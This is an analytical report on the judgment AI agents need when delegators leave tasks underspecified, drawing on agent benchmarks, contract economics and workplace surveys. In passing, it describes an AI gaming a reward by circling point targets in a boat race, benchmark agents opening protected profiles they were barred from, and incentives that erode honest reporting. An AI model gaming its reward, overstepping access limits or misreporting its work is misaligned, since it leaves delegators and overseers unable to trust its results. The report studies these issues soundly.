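# How much unprompted judgment delegated work demands of AI agents

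## What unprompted judgment is and how it could be measured

Delegation means handing work to someone else to carry out. The person or firm that hands it over is the delegator. Employees and contractors have long done delegated work, and AI agents now do it too. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps using software tools such as a browser or a database. An assignment is one piece of work together with whatever the delegator said about it. The delegator usually leaves some things unsaid, and unprompted judgment means settling those things well without instructions on them and without asking. How much unprompted judgment ordinary work requires affects how much AI agents are worth and, some argue, whether developers will end up building AI that pursues goals of its own accord.

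Suppose a sales manager tells an analyst to prepare the monthly sales report for the board. The assignment leaves open at least twelve choices that affect the result, and this report calls each of them a gap.

| Choice the manager left open | Easiest way for the analyst to settle it |
|---|---|
| Calendar month or the company's accounting month | Look it up in the finance calendar |
| Which of two databases holds the official figures | Look it up in the data team's notes |
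| Orders booked or invoices sent | Look it up in last month's report |
| Whether to subtract returns | Look it up in the sales policy |
| Length and layout | Follow convention |
| Rounding and currency | Follow convention |
| Comparison with the previous month or the same month last year | Follow convention |
| Who may see the draft before the board does | Ask |
| Order of the regions in the main table | Guess, since any order will do |
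| What to do about a region that has sent no figures | Infer from what the board needs |
| Whether to mention that one customer accounts for most of the growth | Infer from what the board needs |
| Whether to correct an error in last month's report, and how openly | Infer from what the board needs |

Looking something up takes diligence, and following a convention takes some familiarity with the office. Asking hands the choice back to the manager. Guessing is harmless if every answer is acceptable, but otherwise reckless. The remaining option is to infer the answer from the purpose of the work. The board meets to make decisions, and an unexplained omission of a region from the total would mislead it, so the analyst asks the region for its figure or prints an estimate and labels it as one. Only three of the twelve choices require this kind of inference, so counting all twelve would overstate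 the demand for judgment fourfold.

The sorting depends on the worker, though. A new analyst doesn't know the conventions, and an AI agent that cannot open last month's report has to infer or ask for several answers that would otherwise be easy. Even the easy rows call for a little judgment, because the worker has to notice that returns are an issue before looking up the policy on them.

### Which gaps call for judgment

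Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, turn a similar sorting into a procedure. They delete pieces of information from complete tasks and observe how AI agents cope. A language model first rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and for guessability (whether an agent could infer it from the rest). Its priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). In the sales report, the order of the regions would score 0 because nothing depends on it. A returns rule that is critical (1) but that the analyst could partly guess (0.5) would score 0.5.

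Agents then attempt the reduced task several times. Pu and colleagues class the gap as outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some succeed and the attempts end in different places, and benign if the agents reliably reach the right result. Judgment shows most in the divergent gaps, although luck also affects those results. The outcome-critical gaps are probably not the ones that demand judgment, because the missing item may be something no one could infer, such as an arbitrary file name, and then only a question will help. A gap's class also depends on the agents tested as well as the task, so a better agent can make a divergent gap benign.

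Economists use "judgment" more narrowly. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) starts from the standard model of a decision, in which someone picks an action $x$ and receives a payoff $u(x,\theta)$ that depends on an uncertain state of the world $\theta$. Prediction gives information about $\theta$, and judgment is the effort of finding out what $u$ is. The paper's example is a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. A fraud detector can estimate the chance that the payment is fraudulent, but the bank still has to work out how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to pay a thief. Similarly, the analyst needs prediction to estimate the chance that the missing region reports by Friday, and judgment to decide whether a late report is worse than an incomplete one.

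When work is delegated, the payoffs belong to the manager, so the analyst's judgment consists largely of estimating what someone else would want, which begins to look like prediction again. Agrawal and colleagues assume it is not prediction, because in their model only humans can work out payoffs. That was a reasonable simplification in 2019, but whether it still holds is an empirical question. A companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), fits the manager's position more closely. According to that paper, people exercise judgment when they cannot describe the objective behind a set of decisions well enough to code it. A manager who could write the objective down in full would already have closed most of the gaps, at a specification cost (the time or money spent writing down what the delegator wants).

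An instruction-following agent is an AI agent that carries out its instructions and stops or asks where they end. This limitation matters little when few important gaps in the instructions have to be filled by inference, but when there are many, the delegator has to write longer instructions, deal with interruptions or accept spoiled work.

Leading developers say they want models to use judgment beyond their explicit instructions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contrasts helpfulness with "naive instruction-following". It separates a user's immediate desires from their final goals and from "background desiderata", standards the user might never think to mention. Someone who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. The user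 presumably also wants to keep the same programming language. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) also calls for good judgment in situations that a model's instructions do not explicitly address, while the model stays faithful to human intent and oversight. These statements of intent do not establish how often such situations come up.

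### Discretion allowed, demanded and used

Much of the research on judgment at work is about discretion. The word can refer to the choices a worker may make (discretion allowed), the choices someone must make for the work to get done (discretion demanded), or the choices the worker actually makes (discretion used).

An example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, which appears in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 4 Dworkin, selections from Taking Rights Seriously*, pulls the first two apart. A sergeant with orders to form a team from the most experienced soldiers has no say over the standard but must work out who meets it. A sergeant with orders to pick five men, and nothing more, has all the freedom in the world and needs hardly any judgment to comply. (Others may still criticise the choice, by standards that the order did not set.)

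When a manager leaves something out of an assignment, it may be because the analyst is free to choose, as with the order of the regions, or because the analyst ought to know what to do, as with returns. The wording of the assignment is the same in both cases, so it is hard to measure the demand for judgment by reading assignments.

Dworkin also used "discretion" to mean that no one can overturn the decision. An analyst whose manager reads the draft needs the same judgment as one whose report goes straight to the board, but the first analyst's mistakes do less harm.

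Discretion used is also distinct from discretion granted, and the two need not match. In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013) reviewed research on "street-level bureaucracy", Michael Lipsky's term for the police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who apply public policy to individual people. Hupe found that researchers used "discretion" both for the freedom a rule maker grants and for what officials do with it. The freedom granted might help to explain officials' behaviour, but the discretion they use is the behaviour to be explained. Officials may have discretion de jure, as a recognised right to decide, or only de facto, because no one effectively controls them. Davis's 1969 definition, which Hupe says researchers often quote, includes both kinds, since it gives an officer discretion wherever the *effective* limits on their power leave a free choice between courses of action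 or inaction.

Hupe describes a measure from Riccucci and Meyers that adds up workers' answers on whether agency rules or professional judgment mostly control their decisions. A high score could mean that the rules leave workers free to choose, that the cases force them to choose, or that they make their own choices regardless of what the rules say.

Stewart (1982), in *A Model for Understanding Managerial Jobs and Behavior*, arrived at a related model by interviewing and observing British managers, including pairs who held similar jobs. In this model, a job has a core of demands, an outer boundary of constraints and an area of choices in between. No single manager can use the whole area, because time is limited, some choices rule out others and people differ, so what managers do is a poor guide to what they are free to do. Stewart's "demands" differ somewhat from discretion demanded, since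 they include routine duties like meetings that a manager must attend. The two overlap when a demand fixes the result but leaves the means open, as when a manager must reach a certain turnover and has to decide how.

In the sales report, the analyst is allowed to redesign the layout but copies last month's, so that discretion goes unused. The missing region forces the analyst to make a choice, whether or not anyone has authorized it. A survey question about freedom at work would capture the analyst's freedom over the layout but not the choice about the region. Records of the analyst's actions would show how the analyst handled the region, but not whether the work required a choice there. Most data capture only one of the three quantities. Discretion demanded matters most for an instruction-following agent and is the hardest to observe.

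### Goal, context and constraint gaps

Gaps also differ in what kind of information is missing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 48 complete tasks and six reduced versions of each. Each reduced version makes one of three kinds of information ambiguous or leaves it out. Goal information covers the intended end state, the deliverable and what counts as finished. Context information covers the people, sources, tools and procedures the work depends on. Constraint information covers permitted actions, access and approval rules, and things the worker must leave intact.

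In one of their tasks, which is close to the analyst's, the agent must combine a sales policy with transaction records and produce a summary file and a Word report. The complete version names the authoritative source and includes a sample output with regional totals filled in. The version with ambiguous context tells the agent to work out what applies from "the available task sources". The version with missing context also omits the name of the submission tool and the location of the output files. All the versions keep the same goal and ban on protected data, so that only the context changes.

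Researchers draw these boundaries in different places. Pu and colleagues have a fourth category, inputs, for missing files and data sources. Their constraints include filters and thresholds, such as whether to rank "top customers" by revenue or by number of orders, so they would count the question of whether to subtract returns as a constraint gap. Huang and colleagues use "constraint" more narrowly, to mean a limit on what the worker may do. Their definition is more useful here because a worker can break such a limit and still deliver a report that looks flawless. The board sees correct figures and cannot tell that the analyst opened confidential personnel files to get them.

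Both teams make gaps by deleting information from finished tasks, so every gap exists from the start and someone once knew the answer. Real work also produces gaps that no one could have listed in advance, such as when two databases turn out to disagree or a regional office closes the day before the deadline. Economists call an agreement that does not cover every circumstance an incomplete contract, and it is often cheaper to leave it incomplete. A careful reader of the assignment can find the gaps that exist from the start, but has to watch the work to find those that emerge later.

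Even a careful reader can't detect some gaps in a request. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34 that loses its age limits and becomes a sensible request for all users. They treat such cases as new tasks and exclude them from their test, which is right for a benchmark. Outside a benchmark, a worker given the shortened request would confidently deliver the wrong list.

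### Units of measurement

The measured demand for judgment depends heavily on whether we count jobs, assignments or decisions. Suppose the analyst handles twenty assignments a month, each with twelve open choices. Five of the assignments are underspecified, meaning they have at least one gap that could make a competent worker's result unacceptable, and each of those five includes three choices that call for inference. Judgment is then required in 100 percent of jobs (the analyst's one job), 25 percent of assignments, and about 6 percent of decisions (15 out of 240).

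All three figures cover the same month but measure different things. The share of jobs helps show whether an agent could replace the analyst outright. The share of assignments shows how much work an instruction-following agent could take over if someone sorted the assignments beforehand. The share of decisions roughly indicates how often the agent would have to stop, but this figure is the least stable of the three because anyone can shrink it by counting smaller choices, down to the wording of every sentence.

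What is at stake in an assignment depends on the loss from each badly settled gap, which none of these shares measures. If the worker settles gap $i$ badly with probability $p_i$, causing a loss $L_i$, the expected loss on the assignment is the sum of $p_i L_i$ over its gaps. The order of the regions adds nothing to this sum, even if the analyst picks it carelessly, because a bad order causes no loss. A one-in-ten chance of misleading the board into a 50,000-dollar mistake adds 5,000 dollars, far more than the price of a short phone call. Clarification, a question to the delegator about a gap, has drawbacks, which Pu and colleagues list as interruption, delay and the loss of trust that comes with too many questions. It is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents outweighs these drawbacks.

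Experiments can estimate the loss by comparing results on complete and reduced versions of the same task. Huang and colleagues score completion and compliance separately, and count a run as a success only if the agent finishes the work and respects the constraints. The drop in success between the two versions measures the value of the missing information. It doesn't show how many of the failures better judgment could have prevented, because agents are still scored on requirements that the reduced version leaves out. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete version forbids access to protected profiles. The version with missing constraints omits the ban and invites the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful", yet an agent that opens the protected material still fails on compliance, even though a competent person might well have opened it too. To isolate the judgment that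 the work demands, an experiment would also need to give the same incomplete assignment to competent people and see how many of them get it right.

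## Why delegators leave assignments incomplete: economic theory

A sales manager may have good reasons for leaving twelve choices open. Economists have studied since the 1950s why sensible people make agreements that don't cover everything, and most of the reasons they give apply to a single assignment as well as to a contract.

### Hiring first and choosing the task later

Sometimes the delegator doesn't yet know what needs doing. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) compares two ways to buy work when this happens. In a sales contract, the two sides agree on a specific task and its price. In an employment contract, they agree on a wage and a range of tasks, and the employer chooses among those tasks later.

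The algebra is short, and 鵜野 (2020), in *雇用契約は売買契約とどう違うのか* ("How does an employment contract differ from a sales contract?"), goes through it step by step. Let $x$ be the task and $w$ the wage. The employer's satisfaction is $S_1 = F_1(x) - a_1 w$ and the worker's is $S_2 = F_2(x) + a_2 w$. Here $F_1$ is what the task is worth to the employer, $F_2$ (zero or negative) is how unpleasant it is for the worker, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the weights each puts on money. Multiplying the first equation by $a_2$ and the second by $a_1$ and adding them makes the wage cancel out, which leaves

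$$T(x) = a_2F_1(x) + a_1F_2(x).$$

If both sides know what each task is worth, they should pick the task with the highest $T$ and then negotiate the wage.

Now suppose there are two tasks, $x_a$ and $x_b$, whose worth to the employer ($F_a$ and $F_b$) will only become clear later. On average $x_a$ looks better, so a sales contract would fix $x_a$. Under an employment contract the employer waits, and switches to $x_b$ whenever $F_b > F_a$. Employment is the better deal if

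$$a_2(F_b - F_a) + a_1\big(F_2(x_b) - F_2(x_a)\big),$$

weighted by probability and added up over the cases where $F_b > F_a$, comes out positive.

For example, say the monthly report is worth 100 to the manager for certain, while a study of why a big customer left will be worth either 40 or 140, with equal odds. Assume both money weights are 1 and the analyst is indifferent between the tasks. Fixing the report in advance yields 100. A manager who can wait to learn the study's value gets 140 half the time and 100 otherwise, an average of 120. If the study were worth 0 or 180 instead, its average value would stay at 90, but the gain from waiting would double from 20 to 40.

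The gain also depends on how much the analyst dislikes each task. If the analyst dislikes the study by 30 more than the report, the original gain of 20 shrinks to 5, and if the difference is 50, it becomes a loss of 5. The loss arises because, once the wage is settled, the manager orders whichever task is worth more to the manager, regardless of the analyst's discomfort. If workers trusted an employer to consider their interests, the employer could pay less and ask for a wider range of tasks, but the model has no way to enforce such a promise.

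Employers should leave more choices open when the future is uncertain and the worker doesn't much mind which task comes up. Simon's extended model uses similar criteria to sort the terms of a job. The contract should settle terms on which the two sides' interests conflict sharply, or about which there is little uncertainty. The remaining terms should be left to whichever side would lose more from a bad choice.

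This argument doesn't explain why the two sides couldn't easily strike a new bargain once they learned what the tasks were worth. If they could, a sales contract would do just as well. The economist Robert Gibbons, quoted in the blog post *Four Theories of the Firm* (2006), considers this the main challenge for theories of this kind, which have to describe conditions in which neither a contract beforehand nor renegotiation afterwards leads to the best response.

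Another limitation of Simon's model matters more for AI agents. The employer settles what the contract left open by giving orders. The analyst takes the job without knowing what work March will bring, but in March the manager decides and the analyst complies. This explains incomplete employment contracts much better than incomplete assignments. It also requires little unprompted judgment, so an agent that follows instructions would be an ideal employee in the model.

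### The cost of writing things down

Even a delegator who knows exactly what to do in every case may not want to write it all out. In *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, Battigalli and Maggi (2002) derive incomplete contracts from the cost of describing circumstances and behaviour. The incompleteness takes two forms: discretion, where the contract doesn't specify behaviour in enough detail, and rigidity, where the obligations don't vary enough with circumstances. "Prepare the report in a suitable format" leaves discretion. "Send the report on the fifth of each month" is rigid because it doesn't allow for a region that reports on the sixth.

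Rigid instructions are harder for an instruction-following agent to handle than instructions with obvious gaps. A rigid instruction covers the unusual case but covers it badly, so the agent sends a misleading report on the fifth without noticing any reason to stop. The agent needs judgment to see that the manager wouldn't want the rule to apply. Counting the choices that an assignment leaves open wouldn't capture this problem.

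Contracts can be rigid for political reasons as well as because of writing costs. In *Rigidity of Public Contracts*, Moszoro, Spiller and Stolorz used automated text analysis to compare contracts in regulated industries under public scrutiny with private ones. The public contracts were longer and had more rigid clauses, and rigid clauses became more frequent as elections approached and where politics was more contested. They interpret this as officials using rigid rules to protect themselves from political attack. If so, a delegator who fears blame may write far more than the work requires.

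Deciding what to write also takes time. *Satisficing Contracts*, by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, describes two parties who find it costly to think through future transactions, so they may leave some unspecified and agree only on who will have the right to decide.

 They still tend to resolve conflicts at the outset, much as Simon's model would suggest.

When parties deal with each other repeatedly, they can choose between one contract that covers different circumstances and a series of short contracts. They can also leave some matters to informal understandings that each side keeps for the sake of the relationship. Battigalli and Maggi (2008) model these choices in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, where the cost of writing is proportional to the amount of detail. A manager has a similar choice between a standing rule on returns and a fresh instruction every month.

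### Writing, asking or guessing

Suppose two sales regions might merge partway through the month, and the report could treat them as one region or two. The manager can write a rule in advance, which costs 5 dollars in time. If the regions merge and there is no rule, the analyst can ask, which costs 20 dollars in interruption and delay, or guess, which costs 200 dollars if wrong.

Let $q$ be the chance that the case arises and $p$ the chance of a wrong guess. Writing costs 5 whether or not the case arises. On average, asking costs $20q$ and guessing costs $200pq$.

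| Chance the case arises | Chance of a wrong guess | Write (dollars) | Ask (dollars) | Guess (dollars) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 5.00 | 0.40 | 1.20 | Ask |
| 2% | 5% | 5.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Guess |
| 50% | 30% | 5.00 | 10.00 | 30.00 | Write |
| 50% | 5% | 5.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 | Write or guess |

Asking costs less than guessing whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 10 percent, because a question costs 20 dollars and a wrong guess costs 200. That holds however often the case arises, but the frequency determines whether a rule is worth writing. If the worker would otherwise ask, the manager should write the rule when the case has more than a 25 percent chance of arising. If the worker would guess, and guesses wrong only 5 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A manager can therefore sensibly leave more out of the instructions when the worker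 has better judgment.

Writing a rule is more worthwhile when it can be reused. If the rule has a 2 percent chance of being needed each month, questions cost an average of 40 cents a month, so a 5-dollar rule pays for itself by the thirteenth monthly report. If the worker can guess well, the rule takes 25 reports to break even.

Small risks also add up. Suppose an assignment has a hundred independent cases like this one, each with a 2 percent chance of arising. Writing rules for all of them would cost 500 dollars, while questions about the ones that arise would cost 40 dollars on average, so the manager is right to write no rules. Yet the chance that at least one case arises is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent, so most such assignments would run into something the manager had good reason to leave out.

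A delegator who reasons this way writes a rule for any case whose expected cost is higher than the cost of writing the rule. On these figures, a gap the manager knows about should cost no more than 5 dollars on average. Larger expected losses must come from cases that the manager either misjudged or didn't foresee and therefore couldn't write a rule for.

The example also assumes that the worker notices the gap. If the analyst overlooks it half the time and then in effect guesses, with a 30 percent chance of error, the average cost of a policy of asking doubles from 40 to 80 cents. That is still cheaper than always guessing, but the savings depend on how often the agent notices gaps.

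### When the worker knows more

The manager in the example can answer any question correctly, but in many jobs the worker knows more than the person in charge. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who has the right to decide but no time to study the matter will usually approve whatever the analyst proposes, which gives the analyst real authority.

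In their model, a delegator and a worker consider several projects that look alike at first. Some would turn out badly enough that neither would want to pick blindly. The delegator finds out what the projects are worth with probability $E$, at a cost $g_P(E)$, and the worker finds out with probability $e$, at a cost $g_A(e)$. The delegator's favourite project is worth $B$ to the delegator, and the worker's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to the delegator, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely their interests agree. If the delegator keeps the right to decide, the delegator's expected payoff is

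$$u_P = EB + (1-E)e\alpha B - g_P(E).$$

The first term covers cases where the delegator is informed and chooses. The second covers cases where only the worker is informed and the delegator approves the worker's proposal. Nothing happens if neither is informed.

The worker's effort $e$ satisfies $(1-E)b = g_A'(e)$, where $b$ is the worker's private benefit from getting the project they prefer. The left side shrinks as $E$ grows, because the worker gains less from finding out more when the delegator is more likely to overrule them. If, for illustration, $b = 1$ and effort costs $e^2$, then $e = (1-E)/2$. A delegator who looks into half of all decisions rather than a tenth then reduces the worker's chance of knowing the answer from 45 to 25 percent. Field experiments can show how strongly real workers react to having more or less say in decisions.

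This applies to work where no one knows the right answer in advance. When everyone knows what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking simply improves behaviour.

According to Aghion and Tirole, delegators should hand over decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the worker, and decisions they can trust the worker to make. They should keep decisions they understand well from experience. A delegator who is busy supervising many people loses real authority even without handing anything over. This suggests that assignments will have large gaps when the delegator is overloaded or knows less than the worker, which is also when the delegator is least able to answer questions.

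Workers may also have a reason not to ask questions. In the model, a subordinate who shares information makes it easier for the delegator to investigate and overrule them. Sharing is worthwhile for the subordinate only if the delegator's favourite project would give them a share of their private benefit $b$ greater than $e$. By the same logic, an analyst who wants to keep control of a choice might avoid drawing attention to it with a question, even if asking would take little effort.

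When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what to do. In the theory Oliver Hart and John Moore developed from work by Sanford Grossman and Hart, the owner of an asset decides how to use it in every circumstance the contract leaves out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) summarises the theory's result that joint profit is highest when ownership goes to the side whose decisions outside the contract affect that profit most. The firm owns the databases and the report, so any choice the manager leaves open still belongs to the firm, and the analyst makes it with the firm's permission. The theory covers who fills the gaps in a contract but explains little about how many there are.

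### When only part of the job can be measured

Delegators also leave out things they could easily have specified. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, observe that home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and the clause would be easy to write. They argue that a contractor with a bonus for speed would neglect courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which are hard to measure.

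Consider a worker with two tasks, only the first of which the employer can measure. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on each. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ how much work on one adds to the burden of the other. Let $r$ be the worker's aversion to risk and $\sigma_1^2$ the noise in the measurement. The best bonus per unit of measured output is

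$$s = \frac{B_1 - B_2C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

If measurement is perfect, the denominator is 1. Take $B_1 = 10$ and $C_{12}/C_{22} = 0.5$. The best bonus for the first task is 6 when the unmeasured task is worth 8. It falls to zero when the unmeasured task is worth 20, even though the employer can see the first task perfectly.

If neglecting the unmeasured task would make the whole job worthless, a fixed wage is best even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide their effort as the employer asks. As some evidence for the theory, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research by Anderson and Schmittlein on electronics firms, which found that difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force instead of using independent representatives. That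 supports the prediction about employment and pay, but it isn't direct evidence about how detailed instructions will be.

Still, the theory suggests that more detailed targets can make work worse. If a manager ties an analyst's bonus to punctuality, the analyst has a reason to use their judgment against the report's purpose, for example by dropping the missing region and saying nothing.

### Instructions to AI as incomplete contracts

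Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this literature to AI, treating the reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, as the contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and covering more of them costs money. Some aims can't be expressed in a form that a system can learn from, just as courts can't verify some contract terms. Designers may also leave a reward incomplete because they plan to revise it once they know more.

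People who delegate work to AI agents today mostly write requests in ordinary language to models that a developer has already trained. This involves two incomplete agreements, because the developer couldn't specify everything in training and the delegator doesn't specify everything in the assignment. The agent has to fill the gaps in the assignment with what it learned in training.

Rules and norms outside a human contract fill many of its gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that developers reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the vase doesn't affect its reward. A person paid per box walks around the vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, because law and custom supply an implied term against breaking things. Someone who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a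 bad name or feel guilty.

Implied terms save delegators a lot of writing. The sales manager needn't tell the analyst not to invent figures for the missing region. Norms settle many choices that look open on paper, so in the example above, a worker who knows them has a low chance of guessing wrong. Bentley MacLeod's *Complexity and Contract* makes the related point that when workers must respond to unforeseen events with no chance to renegotiate, the best form of contract depends on how closely the two sides' beliefs agree.

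Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that giving the robot a list of norms wouldn't be enough, because norms depend so much on context. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, it may be right to break the vase. But if the vase is sacred to the patients, breaking it may be wrong after all. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible fails in the first case. They conjecture that AI systems will have to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to count that against taking them. Predicting one user's preferences is a separate problem, because the user may want something the community wouldn't accept.

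### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with human workers is useful only where the models' assumptions hold for AI agents. The assumption about wages fails most clearly, because an AI agent doesn't need a wage to accept one task over another. Without the worker's side of Simon's inequality, only uncertainty about the task remains, and that always favours waiting to specify it. Delegators should therefore want an AI agent to accept a very wide range of orders, limited by the law and the developer's rules instead of the agent's reluctance.

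Reputation only partly works as a penalty for AI agents. An agent that breaks the vase doesn't lose its job or its good name among employers as a person would. The developer can lose customers, but it handles so many assignments that it has little reason to care about any one vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think external penalties are hard to transfer to AI. They look instead to something like guilt, which would mean training the system to treat a predicted judgment of wrongdoing as a loss. This could replace most of what a human contract achieves through the threat of punishment, but if it fails, the delegator has few penalties to fall back on.

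An AI system's interests can differ from its designer's even though the designer chooses its goal. In principle the two share that goal, so the system should need no bonuses, and a manager could check every decision without reducing its effort, which is Aghion and Tirole's worry about supervision. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system follows the reward it received, and wherever that reward differs from what people want, the interests of the system and its designer conflict to some extent. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem therefore arises even though the system earns no wage. A developer that rewards finished tasks and can't measure honest reporting should expect some loss of honesty, just as a school that rewards test scores should expect less attention to creative thinking.

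Communication is still costly, mostly on the human side. An agent can read a fifty-page handbook for very little, but a person has to write it. The agent can help with that too. If it drafts the rule and the manager spends one dollar's worth of time approving it, the rule is worth having as soon as the chance of needing it passes 5 percent, compared with 25 percent before. Questions don't get cheaper in the same way, because they use the manager's attention, and a manager with fifty agents has less of it to spare. If each question came to cost more than 60 dollars, guessing would be the better policy even for the agent that is wrong 30 percent of the time. (Whether the agent is then worth its price also depends on what its errors and the work of reviewing it cost.)

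Human employees also remember the answers. An analyst who asks in January how to treat returns costs the manager 20 dollars once. An agent that starts each month afresh has to ask every month, which costs 240 dollars a year unless someone saves the answer as a standing instruction. Agents probably have less trouble with general norms, such as not breaking vases, because these are well covered in the human writing that models are trained on, than with company-specific facts that this writing leaves out, such as which of two databases the board trusts.

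These models predict that the gap grows with uncertainty, the effort of writing instructions, the delegator's workload and the worker's skill at filling it, but they don't give its size in real assignments. In the merged-regions example, asking was the best policy when the chance of a wrong guess was 30 percent and a waste of money when it was 5 percent, and the manager could not have worked out from theory which figure was right. The models also don't give the number of cases that might arise. If there are a hundred, each with a 2 percent chance, most assignments will run into at least one, but if there are only five, fewer than one in ten will.

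## What surveys, job descriptions and job advertisements show

Estimating the size of the gap requires data. The largest data sets on discretion are surveys of workers, which governments and universities have run for decades, mostly to find out whether jobs are good for people. Nobody designed them to measure how much an assignment leaves unsaid, so their figures need some interpretation.

### Choosing tasks and choosing methods

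In its annual survey of American households, the US Federal Reserve asks employees how much choice they have over which tasks they work on and how they do them. In 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Job Quality*, 55 percent of employees often or always chose how to complete their tasks, but only 33 percent often or always chose the tasks. The Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* gives almost the same figures for 2025, 55 and 32 percent. The 2025 survey reached 13,099 people, as Dan Burns reported, but the percentages cover only those who worked for someone else.

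Employees therefore have more say over how they work than over which tasks they do, and the same division appears in records of AI sessions. The survey questions are about how much discretion employees are allowed, but the answers probably also reflect how much they use, since people judge their freedom partly by what they remember doing. The answers provide little evidence of how much discretion the work demands.

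Control over methods varies more with education than control over tasks does. In 2025, 62 percent of employees with at least a bachelor's degree often or always chose how to work, against 48 percent of those with a high school degree or less. For choosing tasks, the figures were 36 and 27 percent. Employees with a lot of control over their methods were also more likely to have used generative AI at work in the previous month (30 percent, against 20 percent of other employees). If they delegate some of their own work to AI systems, a disproportionate share of those systems' assignments will come from jobs with a lot of freedom over methods, and averages for the whole workforce will understate how much freedom those jobs allow.

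Interviewers for Britain's Skills and Employment Survey visit a random sample of workers at home and ask how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, what tasks they do, how they do them and what quality standards they work to. "A great deal" scores 4, "a fair amount" scores 3, and the two lower answers score 2 and 1. *What is Happening to Participation at Work?*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, averages the four scores, rounds the result and counts a 4 as high discretion. The share of employees with high discretion fell from 62 percent in 1992 to 44 percent in 2012 and 34 percent in 2024. Most of the drop between 1992 and 2012 came before 2001. The samples were 3,855 people in 1992, 3,200 in 2012 and 2,824 in 2024. About a third of those selected in 2024 took part.

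The rounding makes this measure quite sensitive. If halves round up, an employee who answers "a great deal" twice and "a fair amount" twice averages 3.5 and counts as having high discretion. If one of the top answers changes to "a fair amount", the average drops to 3.25 and the employee no longer counts, despite still having at least a fair amount of influence over all four items. A ten-point fall since 2012 could therefore come from many small losses of influence, and it doesn't mean that a tenth of British employees now have no discretion. The measure also includes influence over how hard to work, which has little to do with judgment and which an AI agent wouldn't need.

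Workers' discretion fell especially sharply between 2017 and 2024 among associate professionals (such as technicians), carers and sales staff. Highly skilled workers also lost discretion but still had far more than operatives or shop workers. Like the American questions, the British ones are mainly about how much discretion workers are allowed.

### Strict procedures and unforeseen problems

A special set of questions in the EU's 2022 labour force survey comes a bit closer to measuring how much discretion jobs demand, because one of the questions was about procedures. Sostero (2025), in *Job tasks in the EU*, analysed the answers of 445,343 people.

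Interviewers first asked about autonomy, meaning how much people could influence the order and the content of their tasks. Content includes scope, methods, tools and materials, according to KSH, Hungary's statistical office. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, cautions that the item measures how much influence people think they have, which may differ from their actual influence. *Job autonomy amongst workers in Ireland and the EU* (2024), a bulletin from Ireland's training agency, SOLAS, reports the usual headline figure, that 42 percent of EU workers had a large or very large influence on the order *or* the content of their tasks. Sostero's breakdown shows that this figure depends heavily on including workers who had that much influence on only one of the two.

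| Influence on the order of tasks | Large influence on content | Some | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 23.3% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Some | 3.2% | 17.5% | 7.6% |
| Little or none | 1.2% | 2.7% | 23.0% |

The remaining 10 percent gave no answer. Only 23 percent had a large influence on both, and about as many had little or none on either. The cells with a large influence on at least one add up to 39 percent, slightly less than SOLAS's figure, perhaps because Sostero's data include people who had recently left a job. The self-employed raise the overall figure, since about three-quarters of them had a large influence on order or content, compared with 37 percent of employees. Employees are the better comparison for delegated work.

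Sostero found that 37 percent of people said strict procedures precisely described their tasks "to a large extent" or "to a very large extent", 20 percent said "to some extent", and 32 percent said "to little extent" or "to no extent".

Strict procedures don't necessarily make a job suitable for an instruction-following agent, since they can be too rigid, and a job without them may have such settled conventions that it doesn't need them. People who work under strict procedures also don't report much less autonomy, as they would if procedures removed most choices. In Sostero's data, the correlation between strict procedures and autonomy is −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. In Ireland, SOLAS found that 27 percent of workers with high autonomy had very highly standardised tasks, compared with 36 percent of workers with less autonomy. A pharmacist, for example,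 might have to follow exact rules for dispensing drugs but be free to organise the rest of the day.

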